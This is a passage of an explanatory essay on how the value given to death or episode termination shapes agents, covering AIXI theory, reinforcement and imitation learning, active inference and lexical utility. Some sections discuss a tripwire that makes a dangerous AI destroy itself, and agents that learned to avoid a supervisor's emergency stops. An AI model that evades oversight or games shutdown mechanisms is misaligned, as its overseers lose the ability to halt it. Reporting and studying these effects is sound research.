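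The theorems apply only to the actions AIXI actually takes, so they don't imply that it thinks it would survive any action. In the paper's example, the agent stands near a cliff and can either take a perfectly safe action or jump off. AIXI never jumps. Along the path it follows, the true environment and the safe copy make identical predictions, so its experience gives it no reason to favour the copy, and it can go on believing that a jump would kill it. An agent becomes sure that it can't die only by taking risks and surviving them.

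The same mechanism can make an agent keep avoiding an action that is harmless. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that wants only to keep its code intact. Once it gives enough weight to a world in which a certain action deletes its code for one step, it never tries that action again, so it won't find out if the action has become harmless. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case, the dogmatic prior, in which the agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from one particular policy will bring a reward of 0 forever after. AIXI values that outcome exactly as much as death. If the policy earns reasonably high rewards in the real environment, AIXI follows it forever, even if the alternatives are much better.

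### An agent built to end itself

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* suggests that Theorem 8 could be used to design a tripwire, a mechanism that shuts an AI system down when it becomes dangerous. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself as soon as it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself until it reached superintelligence. Other tripwires need a condition that the agent must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around it. This one needs no explicit condition because death's zero reward is higher than the negative rewards of continuing to exist.

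The paper calls the proposal tentative and identifies two problems. A suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, which is a problem for any design that makes shutdown attractive. Giving the agent a relatively safe way to destroy itself is also a significant design challenge.

The theorem behind the proposal also assumes that the agent already knows which actions are fatal, whereas AIXI would have to work this out without ever having seen an action kill it. Each attempt it survives is evidence that this course of action isn't fatal, and by Theorem 11 its estimate of the risk along the path it follows tends to zero. After enough failed attempts, the agent could conclude that it has no way to end itself. It would then try to bring its negative rewards as close to zero as possible, and nothing in the proposal limits how it might do that.

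### Death or ignorance

So far the agent's goal has been a sum of rewards, so the value of a history that stops is the sum of the rewards received up to that point. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* replaces the sum with a general utility function over histories. The function must be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent that doesn't discount can collect a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t if it acts at step t, waiting one more step is always better.

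A utility function defined only on infinite histories assigns no value to a history that ends. Anyone who generalises AIXI with such a function must therefore choose between the two interpretations of the missing probability that Wyeth and Hutter distinguish, death and ignorance. If the missing probability represents death, the modeller assigns a utility to every finite history. If it represents ignorance, the world continues after a program stops making predictions, so no history ends.

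Under the ignorance reading, the agent's beliefs are a set of ordinary probability distributions, one for each way of spreading the missing probability over the possible continuations. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set. They compute this value with the Choquet integral, a version of expected value for probabilities that don't sum to one. A history that stops is then valued as if the worst possible continuation followed it.

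The two readings give the same values if utility is the discounted sum of rewards and the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then adds nothing, just as death does. AIXI's rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so the standard theory gives no reason to prefer either reading.

The readings differ in the environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous". This is the earlier choice between a safe reward of 1 per step and a reward of 2 with a one-in-two chance that the process stops before each reward. The weights are again 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The safe policy never loses any probability, so it is worth 1 on every reading.

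For the risky policy, let V be its value at the start and D the value credited if the process stops at the first step. With probability 1/2 the agent gets D. Otherwise it gets a reward of 2 with a weight of 1/2, which comes to 1, and then faces the same situation again with every weight halved:

V = ½·D + ½·(1 + ½·V)

This gives V = ⅔·(1 + D), which yields both values given earlier. On the death reading, D is 0 and the risky policy is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. On the ignorance reading, D is 1 and the policy is worth 4/3, so the agent takes the risk. Summing over the possible stopping times confirms the value of 4/3. The process stops at step t with probability 1/2^t, and the history is then worth 2 − 2/2^t, so the average is 2 − 2/3 = 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter note that the ignorance value is higher than 2/3 but don't give the figure.

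There are at least two other ways to treat the missing probability. The first is normalisation, which shares it out among the percepts, as in the safe copy. The risky policy then gives a reward of 2 at every step with no danger, so it is worth 2. The second is Hutter's original definition of value for AIXI with an infinite horizon. It counts the total reward up to a distant step only if the process gets that far, then moves that step out to infinity. Leike and Hutter point out that this amounts to conditioning on surviving forever. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the process, while the other gives a tiny reward and lets the process continue forever with no further reward. An agent that uses the original definition chooses the tiny reward. Meulemans and colleagues also observe that such an agent values only the lives in which it never dies, and they adopt the other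 definition.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Risky policy | Safe policy | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only lives that never end count | 0 | 1 | Safe |
| Death, with nothing afterwards | 2/3 | 1 | Safe |
| Ignorance, with the worst continuation | 4/3 | 1 | Risky |
| Normalisation | 2 | 1 | Risky |

The first row assigns a value of 0 to any life that ends, regardless of the rewards received before the end. In effect, this baseline is a penalty that cancels everything the agent has earned. If every available policy carried the same constant risk of death, all of them would be worth 0, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

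### Shifting the rewards again

The ignorance reading removes the reversal in Theorem 8. Adding a constant to every reward changes the value of the worst continuation by the same amount as everything else, so the agent's choices stay the same. Suppose we subtract 3 from each reward in the perilous environment, which makes them −2 and −1. The safe policy is now worth −2. On the death reading, the risky policy is worth −1/3, so the agent switches from safe to risky and eventually dies. On the ignorance reading, the risky policy is worth −5/3, which is better than the safe policy by 1/3, the same margin as before the shift.

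An agent that reasons this way never strictly prefers a fatal action, whatever the range of its rewards, because it always values the missing probability as the worst possible outcome. But it isn't necessarily cautious, as its choice in the perilous environment shows.

Under the ignorance reading, the agent's behaviour depends on the lowest reward in the list of possible percepts, rather than on where zero lies on the reward scale, as it does under the death reading. The lowest listed reward determines the worst continuation even if the environment never gives that reward. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0 to the list in the perilous environment and changes nothing else. The worst continuation is now an endless run of zeros, so the risky policy's value falls back to 2/3 and the agent chooses the safe policy.

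### What a computer can approximate

The readings also differ in how well a computer could approximate a policy's value. The computer could run all the programs in the mixture for longer and longer, updating its estimate as they print more output. At any moment, some programs will have printed nothing for a long time, and nobody can tell whether they will ever print more.

On the ignorance reading, the agent estimates value by assuming the worst about every program that is currently printing nothing. If one of them produces another percept, the result can only match or improve on that assumption, so the estimate never falls. Wyeth and Hutter show that the value is then lower semicomputable, meaning a computer can approach it from below, provided the utility function is continuous, non-negative and itself lower semicomputable.

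On the death reading, the same holds if the rewards are non-negative and include 0, because each new percept either adds to the total or leaves it unchanged. It generally fails with negative rewards, because a program that seemed to have stopped may later produce a penalty, which lowers the estimate. If some rewards are positive and others negative, the estimate can move in either direction.

The practical gain is small because the main result on approximating AIXI needs only limit computability, a weaker property in which a computer's estimates eventually settle on the right answer but may rise and fall on the way. Leike and Hutter proved that if rewards are non-negative and count even when the agent later dies, some limit-computable agent comes within any chosen margin of the best possible value. They also showed that such an agent may not exist under the original definition, which counts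 rewards only if the agent lives forever. They gave this as their reason for changing the definition, and said they did not want to enter the philosophical debate about whether an environment can end.

### Which reading fits

Wyeth repeats his doubts about the death reading in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short summary of the work on ignorance. His reasons include that a program can stop producing output for reasons unrelated to any danger to the agent, and that AIXI is outside its environment. If someone destroyed the machine AIXI was running on, AIXI might well have predicted endless blank percepts rather than an end to all percepts. The value it assigned to its own destruction would then be the reward it expected to come with the blanks, and the semimeasure loss would not affect that value.

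Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the ignorance reading also has a weakness, because not knowing what comes next is not in itself a reason to assume the worst. An agent can't steer a future it can't predict, so it should expect that future to go less well than one it can plan for. That justifies some pessimism, but not treating every unknown future as the worst possible.

Normalisation avoids the pessimism, and a learning result supports it. Wyeth and Hutter report, from earlier work on prediction, that the universal predictor can fail to learn a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it and an adversary chooses the other bits. The normalised version always learns this pattern. If the missing probability were a real chance of death, discarding it should make predictions worse. This test could not show that, because its sequences never end, so any probability reserved for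 an ending was bound to count as an error.

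## What the value of termination does to agents that learn

AIXI's zero for death follows from a definition. In an agent trained by trial and error, the zero usually comes from one line of code. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, V, of the future reward that each state is worth. After every step they move the estimate for the state just left towards a target:

target = r + γ·(1 − done)·V(s′)

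Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state that followed, and "done" is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 if it hasn't. During an episode, the target includes the value of the next state. At the end, the factor (1 − done) removes that value, which sets B to zero. A programmer who marks an episode as finished therefore also chooses the ending's value, often without meaning to.

### When a supervisor stops the agent

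The target should omit the future value, γV(s′), after a termination but keep it after a truncation, such as a time limit. An emergency stop is harder to classify, because it comes from outside the task but the agent's behaviour usually causes it.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, encountered this problem while training agents under a supervisor that can halt them. They start with a policy that already has some skill, for instance from copying demonstrations, and then improve it. The agent gets a reward of −1 whenever the supervisor halts it, and another term in its objective keeps it close to the original policy. In the experiments, the supervisor is a program that usually halts the agent when its action is much worse than the one an expert policy would have taken.

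One test used Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a landing pad. The penalty for a stop was set to zero, so the agent had only closeness to the original policy to optimise, and training should have changed nothing. But each stop was coded as a termination. The agent learned to avoid stops anyway, and its rate of successful landings collapsed.

Their explanation is that an agent whose episode ends early loses all the reward it would have collected later, and this loss outweighs the other terms. Suppose the state after the stop is worth 20 and γ is 0.99. With a penalty of 1, the target is −1 if the stop is coded as a termination and 18.8 if it is coded as a point from which the episode could have continued. Coding it as a termination therefore raises the loss from 1 to 20.8, and setting the penalty to zero still leaves a loss of 19.8.

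A lander can avoid being stopped without landing, by staying away from the ground. Agents trained with an earlier method, which has no term for keeping the policy close to the original, did this when the supervisor stopped only landers that descended too fast near the ground.

Pronovost and colleagues corrected the problem by treating a stop as a truncation. When the supervisor intervenes, the target for that step changes from −e to −e + γV(s′), where e is 1 for an intervention and 0 otherwise. An intervention then lowers the target by exactly 1, however valuable the future is. They also chose this because their proofs assume that the supervisor's presence doesn't change which states follow which actions. The choice fits their tests, which ran the finished policies without a supervisor. If a stop meant that the robot had been wrecked, it would be a mistake to count its future as intact.

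### Survival and termination bias in imitation learning

The Lunar Lander researchers knew what rewards they had set, but an imitation learning agent is given no rewards and has to learn from an expert's demonstrations. The sign of its rewards may therefore depend on which formula the programmer happened to choose to calculate them.

A widely used method is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. For any state and action, the discriminator gives a probability D that the pair came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward when D is higher. Three formulas are common:

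- −log(1 − D), which is always positive
- log D, which is always negative
- log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above one half and negative when it is below

All three formulas increase with D, so they rank single actions the same way, by how closely each resembles the expert's. They differ in the incentive they give the agent to keep acting. If the agent imitates so well that the discriminator can only guess, D is one half everywhere and the rewards per step are 0.69, −0.69 and 0. With γ at 0.99, continuing forever then has a value of 69, −69 or 0, while ending the episode has a value of 0 in each case. Survival bias is the tendency to prolong an episode because its rewards are positive, and termination bias is the tendency to cut it short because they are negative, regardless of what the expert was trying to do.

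Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced both biases to the zero reward that these methods implicitly assign to absorbing states. In their three-state example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. An imitator could instead return from state 2 to state 1 once before going on to the goal.

Suppose the discriminator has fully adapted to an imitator that makes this detour. Moves from 1 to 2 are half of the expert's moves and half of the imitator's, so D is 1/2 and the positive formula gives a reward of 0.69. Moves to the goal are half of the expert's but only a quarter of the imitator's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The expert never goes back, so the reward for going back is 0. With γ at 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour, so the imitator does better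 by not copying the expert. The expert's route gives more only if γ is below about 0.73, far lower than the values people normally use.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator to reward an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. The discriminator output one half for every input, so the agent earned 0.69 for each step it stayed up. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one that had directly copied the expert's actions. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) similarly reports that, depending on the environment, even a constant reward can outperform the positive or the negative formula.

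### Learning the baseline from the expert

The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is to learn the value of the ending along with everything else. When an episode ends, the algorithm adds an absorbing state to the record, both for the expert and for the agent. An extra input, set to 1, marks this state, and all its other inputs are 0. The discriminator then assigns it a reward like any other state, depending on how often the expert ends up there compared with the agent. The return from the final step T becomes

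R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ·r(s_a) + γ²·r(s_a) + …

where s_a is the absorbing state. As for any absorbing state, B is r(s_a)/(1−γ), but here the demonstrations determine r(s_a). Kostrikov and colleagues also tried putting this closed form straight into the code, but training was much less stable than when the algorithm learned the absorbing state's value step by step.

They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, which human demonstrators controlled in virtual reality. The arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With the positive formula and the usual absorbing reward of zero, the agent failed completely even with 600 demonstrations. With a learned absorbing reward, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators. They also report that their algorithm needs about a tenth as much practice as earlier ones on average, but that gain comes mainly from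 reusing old experience.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show how large B has to be in a simple case. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for each action the expert would take and 0 for any other. An agent one step from the goal gets R for finishing and nothing more. If it instead alternates forever between a wrong action and a right one, its return is γR/(1−γ²), which is at least R whenever γ is 0.618 or higher. At γ = 0.99, the loop's return is 49.7R. B has to exceed about 49.2R to make finishing better, which corresponds to a learned absorbing reward of just under half of R per step.

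Their own solution leaves B at zero and uses the third formula, which they call neutral because it can take either sign. If a perfect discriminator gives a reward of R for a right action and −R for a wrong one, the loop near the goal is worth −R/(1+γ), or about −0.5R, and finishing is worth R. A wrong action that ends the episode early also gets −R, where the expert's action would have got R. So the agent does best by following the expert to the end.

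They compared the formulas in five small grid worlds. In two of them, Empty and DoorKey, an episode can end only in success. In the other three, it can also end in failure if the agent opens the wrong door, opens two doors in the wrong order or touches lava. The table gives the share of 60 test episodes in which the agent completed the task.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
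|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative, log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Constant penalty, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral, log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The agents with positive rewards wandered until time ran out. A constant penalty was enough to solve Empty, where the agent can end the episode early only by succeeding. In GoToDoor, the agent with the same penalty went to the nearest door, which was only sometimes the correct one.

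The learned absorbing reward did worst where an episode could end in several ways. Jena and colleagues argue that it can't distinguish these endings. The discriminator's input includes the last action, so opening the wrong door earns less at that step. But both doors lead to the same absorbing state, and with γ at 0.99 its value is 100 times its reward per step, which can outweigh the difference. A separate absorbing state for each kind of ending would avoid this, but there would be more to learn. The comparison used only three training runs per method, and Jena and colleagues rebuilt the absorbing-state method with a different learning algorithm from the original.

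### Which formula works, and why

The neutral formula did much worse in another study. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang and Li, 2021) tested eight reward formulas on six simulated robots, on a scale where the expert scores 1. With the learning algorithm PPO, the positive formula scored above 0.9 on all six robots, while the neutral and negative formulas both scored roughly zero on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Wang and Li concluded that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought, and termination bias more common.

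Their choice of tasks explains much of this. Ant, Hopper and Walker2d are walking robots, and an episode that ends early usually means the robot has failed, so a bias towards survival helps. The sign of the reward mattered only in these tasks, where the agent can affect when an episode ends. On HalfCheetah and Reacher, where every episode has a fixed length, all three formulas scored 0.88 or more.

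The neutral formula can also fail early in training. Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out that a discriminator can easily recognise an untrained agent, so D is low for almost everything the agent does. The neutral formula then gives negative rewards nearly everywhere, and the agent learns to fall over quickly before it has learned to imitate anything. The argument for neutral rewards depends on a discriminator that already gives positive rewards for every correct action.

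In the largest comparison, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks and tested the reward formula separately from the value given to endings. In five of the tasks, episodes vary in length, and longer ones tend to go with better behaviour. On those five, the positive formula did far better than the others when the code gave endings a value of zero. Its lead disappeared when the code included a learned absorbing state, which suggests that much of its success had come from a bias toward longer episodes rather than from imitation. With the absorbing state, the neutral formula did best on every task where the demonstrations came from a trained agent, and the positive formula did best with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues call the absorbing state crucial when episodes vary in length.

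Newer methods have again assumed that absorbing states are worth zero. One is IQ-Learn (2021), which learns the value of each action directly, without a separate reward model. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) replaced the zero with the closed form r/(1−γ), where r is the absorbing state's reward. LS-IQ keeps rewards within fixed limits, which makes the closed form easier to use than it was in 2018. If the limits are −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99, B must lie between −100 and 100. LS-IQ outperformed earlier methods, particularly in environments with absorbing states.

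### Shifts that upset learning but not the goal

After someone changes the sign of an agent's rewards, the agent can fail because of its learning algorithm as well as because of a bad baseline. In Wang and Li's experiments on BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, the same neutral formula did poorly with the learning algorithm PPO and very well with another, TD3.

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) isolated this effect. Its agents defend a simulated computer network against an attacker, and every episode lasts exactly 100 steps whatever the agent does. Adding a constant to each reward therefore can't change which policy is best. The agent earns 1 for each step on which no machine is compromised and 0 otherwise. The researchers subtracted a constant c from both rewards, trying five values from −0.5 to 1.5 on a network of ten machines. At first, c had a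 significant effect on performance.

They traced the effect to the way a standard version of PPO updates its networks. PPO trains a policy and a value estimate together, and this version limits the combined size of the two updates. Subtracting c moves the values by about −c/(1−γ). With γ at 0.92 and c at 1.5, the value of a fully compromised network falls from 0 to −18.75. The estimates start near zero, so the shift produces large errors, and correcting them uses up most of the permitted update, leaving little for improving the policy. On average, the value updates were 4.3 times as large as the policy updates when c was 0 and 14.4 times as large when c was 1.5. Setting c to −0.5, which shifts the values in the other direction, also raised the ratio, to 7.7.

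Bates and colleagues then gave the policy and the value estimate separate networks with separate limits, and tuned some other settings. These changes removed most of the effect. When the defender had only two possible actions and the attacker moved first, all 25 training runs found the best policy at each of the five shifts. Some differences remained in harder versions. With an extra action and a varying order of moves, an average of 2.0 to 2.7 machines were compromised for shifts up to 1, but 5.0 for a shift of 1.5.

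In a task like Hopper, where the agent influences when an episode ends, adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best and can also disrupt learning. You can't tell from a poor score which of these caused it. One way to find out is to add the same constant to the absorbing state's reward. That restores the original goal, so any remaining trouble must come from the learning algorithm.

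### Three costs for starvation

The effect of the baseline is easier to see when the agent doesn't have to learn by trial and error. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) calculated their agents' policies directly, by updating the values of all the states in a small world until the values stopped changing. They compared three values for death.

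The world is a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. The agent can store up to 30 units of energy. Each step uses one unit, and landing on a source that has food adds 15. Food comes and goes at random, and the agent can see whether a source has any only when it is on it. At zero energy the agent dies and can't move again.

One of the agents follows active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to bring about the states it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. It minimises expected free energy, which has two parts. Risk measures how far the states the agent expects differ from those it prefers, and ambiguity measures how uninformative its observations will be. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made the agent indifferent between all living states and gave the state of having no energy a preference of 10^−6, on a scale where preferences work like probabilities.

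The calculation also needs a terminal cost for being dead, G⁺, which equals −B. The preference of 10^−6 for death implies the value of G⁺. Each step spent dead has a risk of −ln(10^−6), or 13.8. A dead agent incurs this risk at every step forever, so G⁺ is 13.8/(1 − γ), or about 1,382 when γ is 0.99. Conversely, any terminal cost G⁺ implies a preference for death of exp(−G⁺(1 − γ)). This formula produced the third column of the table.

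| Terminal cost G⁺ | B | Implied preference for death | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Random and self-destructive |
| 100 | −100 | 0.37 | Survives and explores |
| 1,382 | −1,382 | 0.000001 | Long-lived but nearly deterministic |

These descriptions apply to agents that choose partly at random. A parameter, d, controls how consistently the agent picks the action with the lowest cost. At low d the agent often picks other actions, and as d rises its choices become deterministic.

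With a terminal cost of 0 and d below about 2.5, the calculated value is better for a nearly starved agent than for a well-fed one. Under the paper's formula, the agent still incurs a penalty of 13.8 for the step on which it dies, but none after that. A living agent that moves at random keeps incurring a penalty for ambiguity whenever it is away from food. Dying ends those penalties, much as it ends the negative rewards of an agent in Theorem 8. At low d, the agent also behaves almost as randomly when it is about to starve as when it has plenty of energy.

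With a terminal penalty of 1,382, the agent is extremely cautious. Once its energy falls below about 10 to 15, almost all the randomness in its behaviour disappears, whatever d is. It lives far longer than the other two, but it uses only a small part of the grid.

At 100, the agent avoids death and still varies what it does, and it varies more when it has energy to spare. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used this value for the rest of the paper because it was the only one of the three that produced both survival and exploration. By their own derivation, however, it is inconsistent with the agent's stated preferences. The agent assigns death a preference of one in a million on the step when it dies and 0.37 on every step after that. In effect, they tuned B to get the behaviour they wanted to study. This is reasonable, but their comparisons between active inference and other theories depend on that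 choice.

The choice of G⁺ made almost no difference to agents with a high d. The authors explain that a deterministic agent needs to know only which action has the lowest cost, and that the terminal cost raises the cost of every action by nearly the same amount. An agent that chooses partly at random also responds to the size of the gaps between costs, so changing G⁺ can change its behaviour even if the ranking of its actions stays the same.

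This insensitivity comes from the grid world and wouldn't hold for every deterministic agent. The agent that chose between safe, risky and exit was also deterministic, and as B rose, it changed its choice twice. In the grid world, staying close to food keeps both the running costs and the chance of starving low, so the same action tends to be best at all three terminal costs.

### An agent for which death is worth zero

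The paper's other main agent follows the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent should keep its future as varied as possible. Its reward at each step is the entropy of its choice of action, which measures how unpredictable that choice is. The entropy is 0 if the agent is certain to take one action and ln 5, or about 1.61, if all five actions are equally likely.

A dead agent has only one action, staying where it is, so its entropy is 0 at every step and B is 0. The same value made the active-inference agent self-destructive, but here it has the opposite effect because the agent's rewards are never negative. No future can be worth less than death, and any future with some freedom of action is worth more, so the designer doesn't have to add a separate preference for staying alive.

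When the maximum-occupancy agent has more than about 15 units of energy, it roams widely and switches between the two food sources. Below that level, it heads for food much more directly. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared it with an active-inference agent with d = 0.8, which lives about as long and acts about as unpredictably. The maximum-occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and spent 26% of its time standing on a food source, while the active-inference agent travelled between them 3.8 times and spent 41% of its time on one.

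Giving death the lowest value on the scale, zero, doesn't make the maximum-occupancy agent as safe as it could be. An active-inference agent with a d of 10 lived much longer, surviving for an average of 4,883 steps by spending nearly all its time on one food source. The maximum-occupancy agent gives up some safety because it may value a longer life with little variety less than a shorter one with more.

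The paper stresses that this agent needed no tuning, and the zero it assigns to death does follow from the definition of its reward. Subtracting a constant from the reward at every living step could still remove the protection. If the constant were 2, even the freest possible life would earn −0.39 per step.

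## Death as the worst outcome, or as infinitely bad

The maximum-occupancy agent gave death the lowest value on its scale and still ran some risk of starving. People who call death the worst thing that can happen often mean something stronger, for example that no ordinary gain could justify any chance of dying. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- Death is the lowest point on a bounded scale. No outcome has a lower utility, but the utility of death is finite.
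- Death has a utility of minus infinity.
- Avoiding death has lexical priority. The agent compares options by their chance of death, and everything else only breaks ties.

### A finite worst outcome

Suppose an agent's present situation has a utility of b, an improvement would raise it to a, and death has a utility of d. A gamble offers the improvement but carries a probability p of death, so its expected utility is (1 − p)a + pd. The agent accepts if this is at least b, which means

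p ≤ (a − b)/(a − d)

The highest probability of death the agent will accept is the utility it stands to gain divided by the difference in utility between the improved situation and death. This limit is 2/3 for the agent that valued death at 0, poverty at 1 and riches at 3. If death is a million units worse than the present and an extra $10 adds one unit, the limit is about one in a million. For any finite utility of death, however low, the limit stays above zero as long as there is something to gain.

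Calling death the worst outcome ranks it below every other outcome but doesn't specify how much worse it is. Suppose a patient's life has a utility of 0.1 on a scale where death is 0 and the best possible life is 1. If an operation would raise this to 0.9, the patient should accept it even with an 88% chance of dying during the operation.

The formula can also be used to infer utilities from choices. Frank Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, proposed measuring utilities by finding the gamble that a person ranks equal to a sure outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this method with holiday destinations. By the same method, if someone would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of death for $10, the utility they would lose by dying is 999,999 times what they would gain from the $10.

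### An infinite loss

Some people hold that no number of mild headaches could be as bad as one death. If each headache adds the same disutility, enough of them will outweigh any finite loss. The only way to express this view on a single scale is then to make death infinitely bad.

Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, uses an example to show the problem. A doctor has three medicines for a disease that is fatal if untreated. All three cure it, but each has some chance of causing a fatal reaction. The last column of the table shows the lexical alternative, which gives each option two numbers.

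| Option | Chance of death | Expected utility, death 0 and life 1 | Expected utility, death −∞ | Lexical utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 | 0 | −∞ | (−1, 0) |
| Medicine 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Medicine 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Medicine 3 | 0.00000001 | 0.99999999 | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |

Minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity, so the four options tie. Expected utility theory permits any option that no other option beats, so the doctor may give any of the medicines, or none. An option with no chance of death would beat all four, however bad its other effects were, but real choices rarely include one.

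An agent that assigns death a utility of minus infinity has no reason to prefer dying in fifty years to dying today, even if it discounts the future. A policy is worth R + D·B, where R is the expected reward while alive, D is the expected discount factor at death, and B is the utility assigned to death. If B is minus infinity, every policy with D above zero is worth minus infinity.

Treating death as an infinite loss violates both the continuity axiom and the strict form of independence. Under strict independence, replacing one possible outcome of a gamble with a better one always improves the gamble. An even chance of life or death should therefore be better than certain death, but if death is infinitely bad, the two have equal expected utility.

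### Hausner's lexicographic utilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered a different way to drop the continuity axiom, and Melvin Hausner developed it in 1954. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), he used a theorem about ordered spaces that he had published with J. G. Wendel two years earlier. Peter Fishburn gave a simpler derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971).

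*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states Hausner's result in modern form. An agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if they can be represented by an ordered list of utilities, each averaged over the possible outcomes. The first utility decides between two options unless it ties, then the second decides, and so on. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, the list needs only one utility, and the theory is ordinary expected utility.

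For death, the lexical agent needs only two numbers for each option. It first compares minus the chance of dying, then the expected utility of everything else. This gives the doctor's options a clear ranking, with medicine 3 at the top. The agent can still act when every option is dangerous, because it can always pick the least dangerous one.

But it will accept any other harm for a tiny reduction in the risk of death. Suppose medicine 3, which kills one patient in 100 million, also caused a year of severe pain, and a painless alternative killed two in 100 million. The lexical agent would choose medicine 3. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, consider scoring life as 1 and death as 0, so that any difference between outcomes is large. They point out that this doesn't remove the problem, because the chance of death can still vary by arbitrarily small amounts.

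*A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) applies the rule to human extinction. Before the first run of the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. CERN's safety review found no danger. Stefánsson thinks the critics were almost certainly wrong, but that nobody could be 100% sure. If their arguments raised the probability of extinction at all, the lexical rule required CERN to abandon the experiment, whatever its benefits. Two options rarely carry exactly the same risk, so ordinary benefits hardly ever matter under this rule.

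The rule also has to specify which chance of death it means. Everyone dies eventually, so a person's chance of ever dying is 1 under every option. If the rule used that chance, the first numbers would always tie and death would not affect the decision. One remedy is to use the chance of dying within some period. Another is to use D, which also depends on how soon death comes. But an agent that minimised D before considering R would give up any amount of reward to postpone its death by a moment.

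### The argument from small risks

The dispute over continuity began soon after von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory. In 1953, the economist Armen Alchian described a case that Gustafsson retells in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one bar to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of sudden death for a chance of the second bar. These preferences violate continuity, and many people find them reasonable.

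Kenneth Arrow defended the continuity axiom as a harmless simplification, in a passage quoted in *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021). He compared receiving nothing at no risk with receiving one cent and an extremely small chance of death. The axiom requires the agent to prefer the cent once that chance is small enough, but it doesn't specify how small. Arrow suggested that this might mean 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹⁰. Taking a cent for a one-in-a-million chance of death prices a life at about $10,000, while at one in ten billion the price is $100 million.

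Others defend continuity by pointing to the risks people take for small gains, such as crossing a street to pick up a dropped $10 bill. In Smith's example, people drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, although the drive has perhaps a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. Anyone who does this with the risk in mind isn't giving lexical priority to avoiding death.

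People's willingness to risk death on a short drive doesn't show that rationality requires continuity. They seldom think about the danger, so their behaviour may be a mistake by their own standards. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz add that even if taking such risks is reasonable, refusing them might be reasonable too. As a requirement of rationality, the continuity axiom would have to rule out refusal.

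Refusals can add up, however. Someone who turns down a dollar a million times, each time to avoid a one-in-ten-billion chance of death, gives up a million dollars to avoid a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that a decision can be reasonable in isolation even if it would be unreasonable as a general policy. This doesn't help a person who would accept the million dollars and the whole risk as a single offer, because refusing each part leaves them with the outcome they consider worse. Someone who would also refuse the single offer is at least consistent.

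Gustafsson tries to show that refusal is irrational in any case. In the example, Alchian's candy lover has a ticket that will almost certainly get them two bars but otherwise brings sudden death. They would rather have one bar for certain than keep the ticket. They also prefer two bars minus a small fee to one bar, so they will pay the fee to exchange the ticket for a guaranteed two bars. They will pay the same fee whether the chance of death is one in a thousand or one in a trillion, so a seller can collect it for removing almost no risk.

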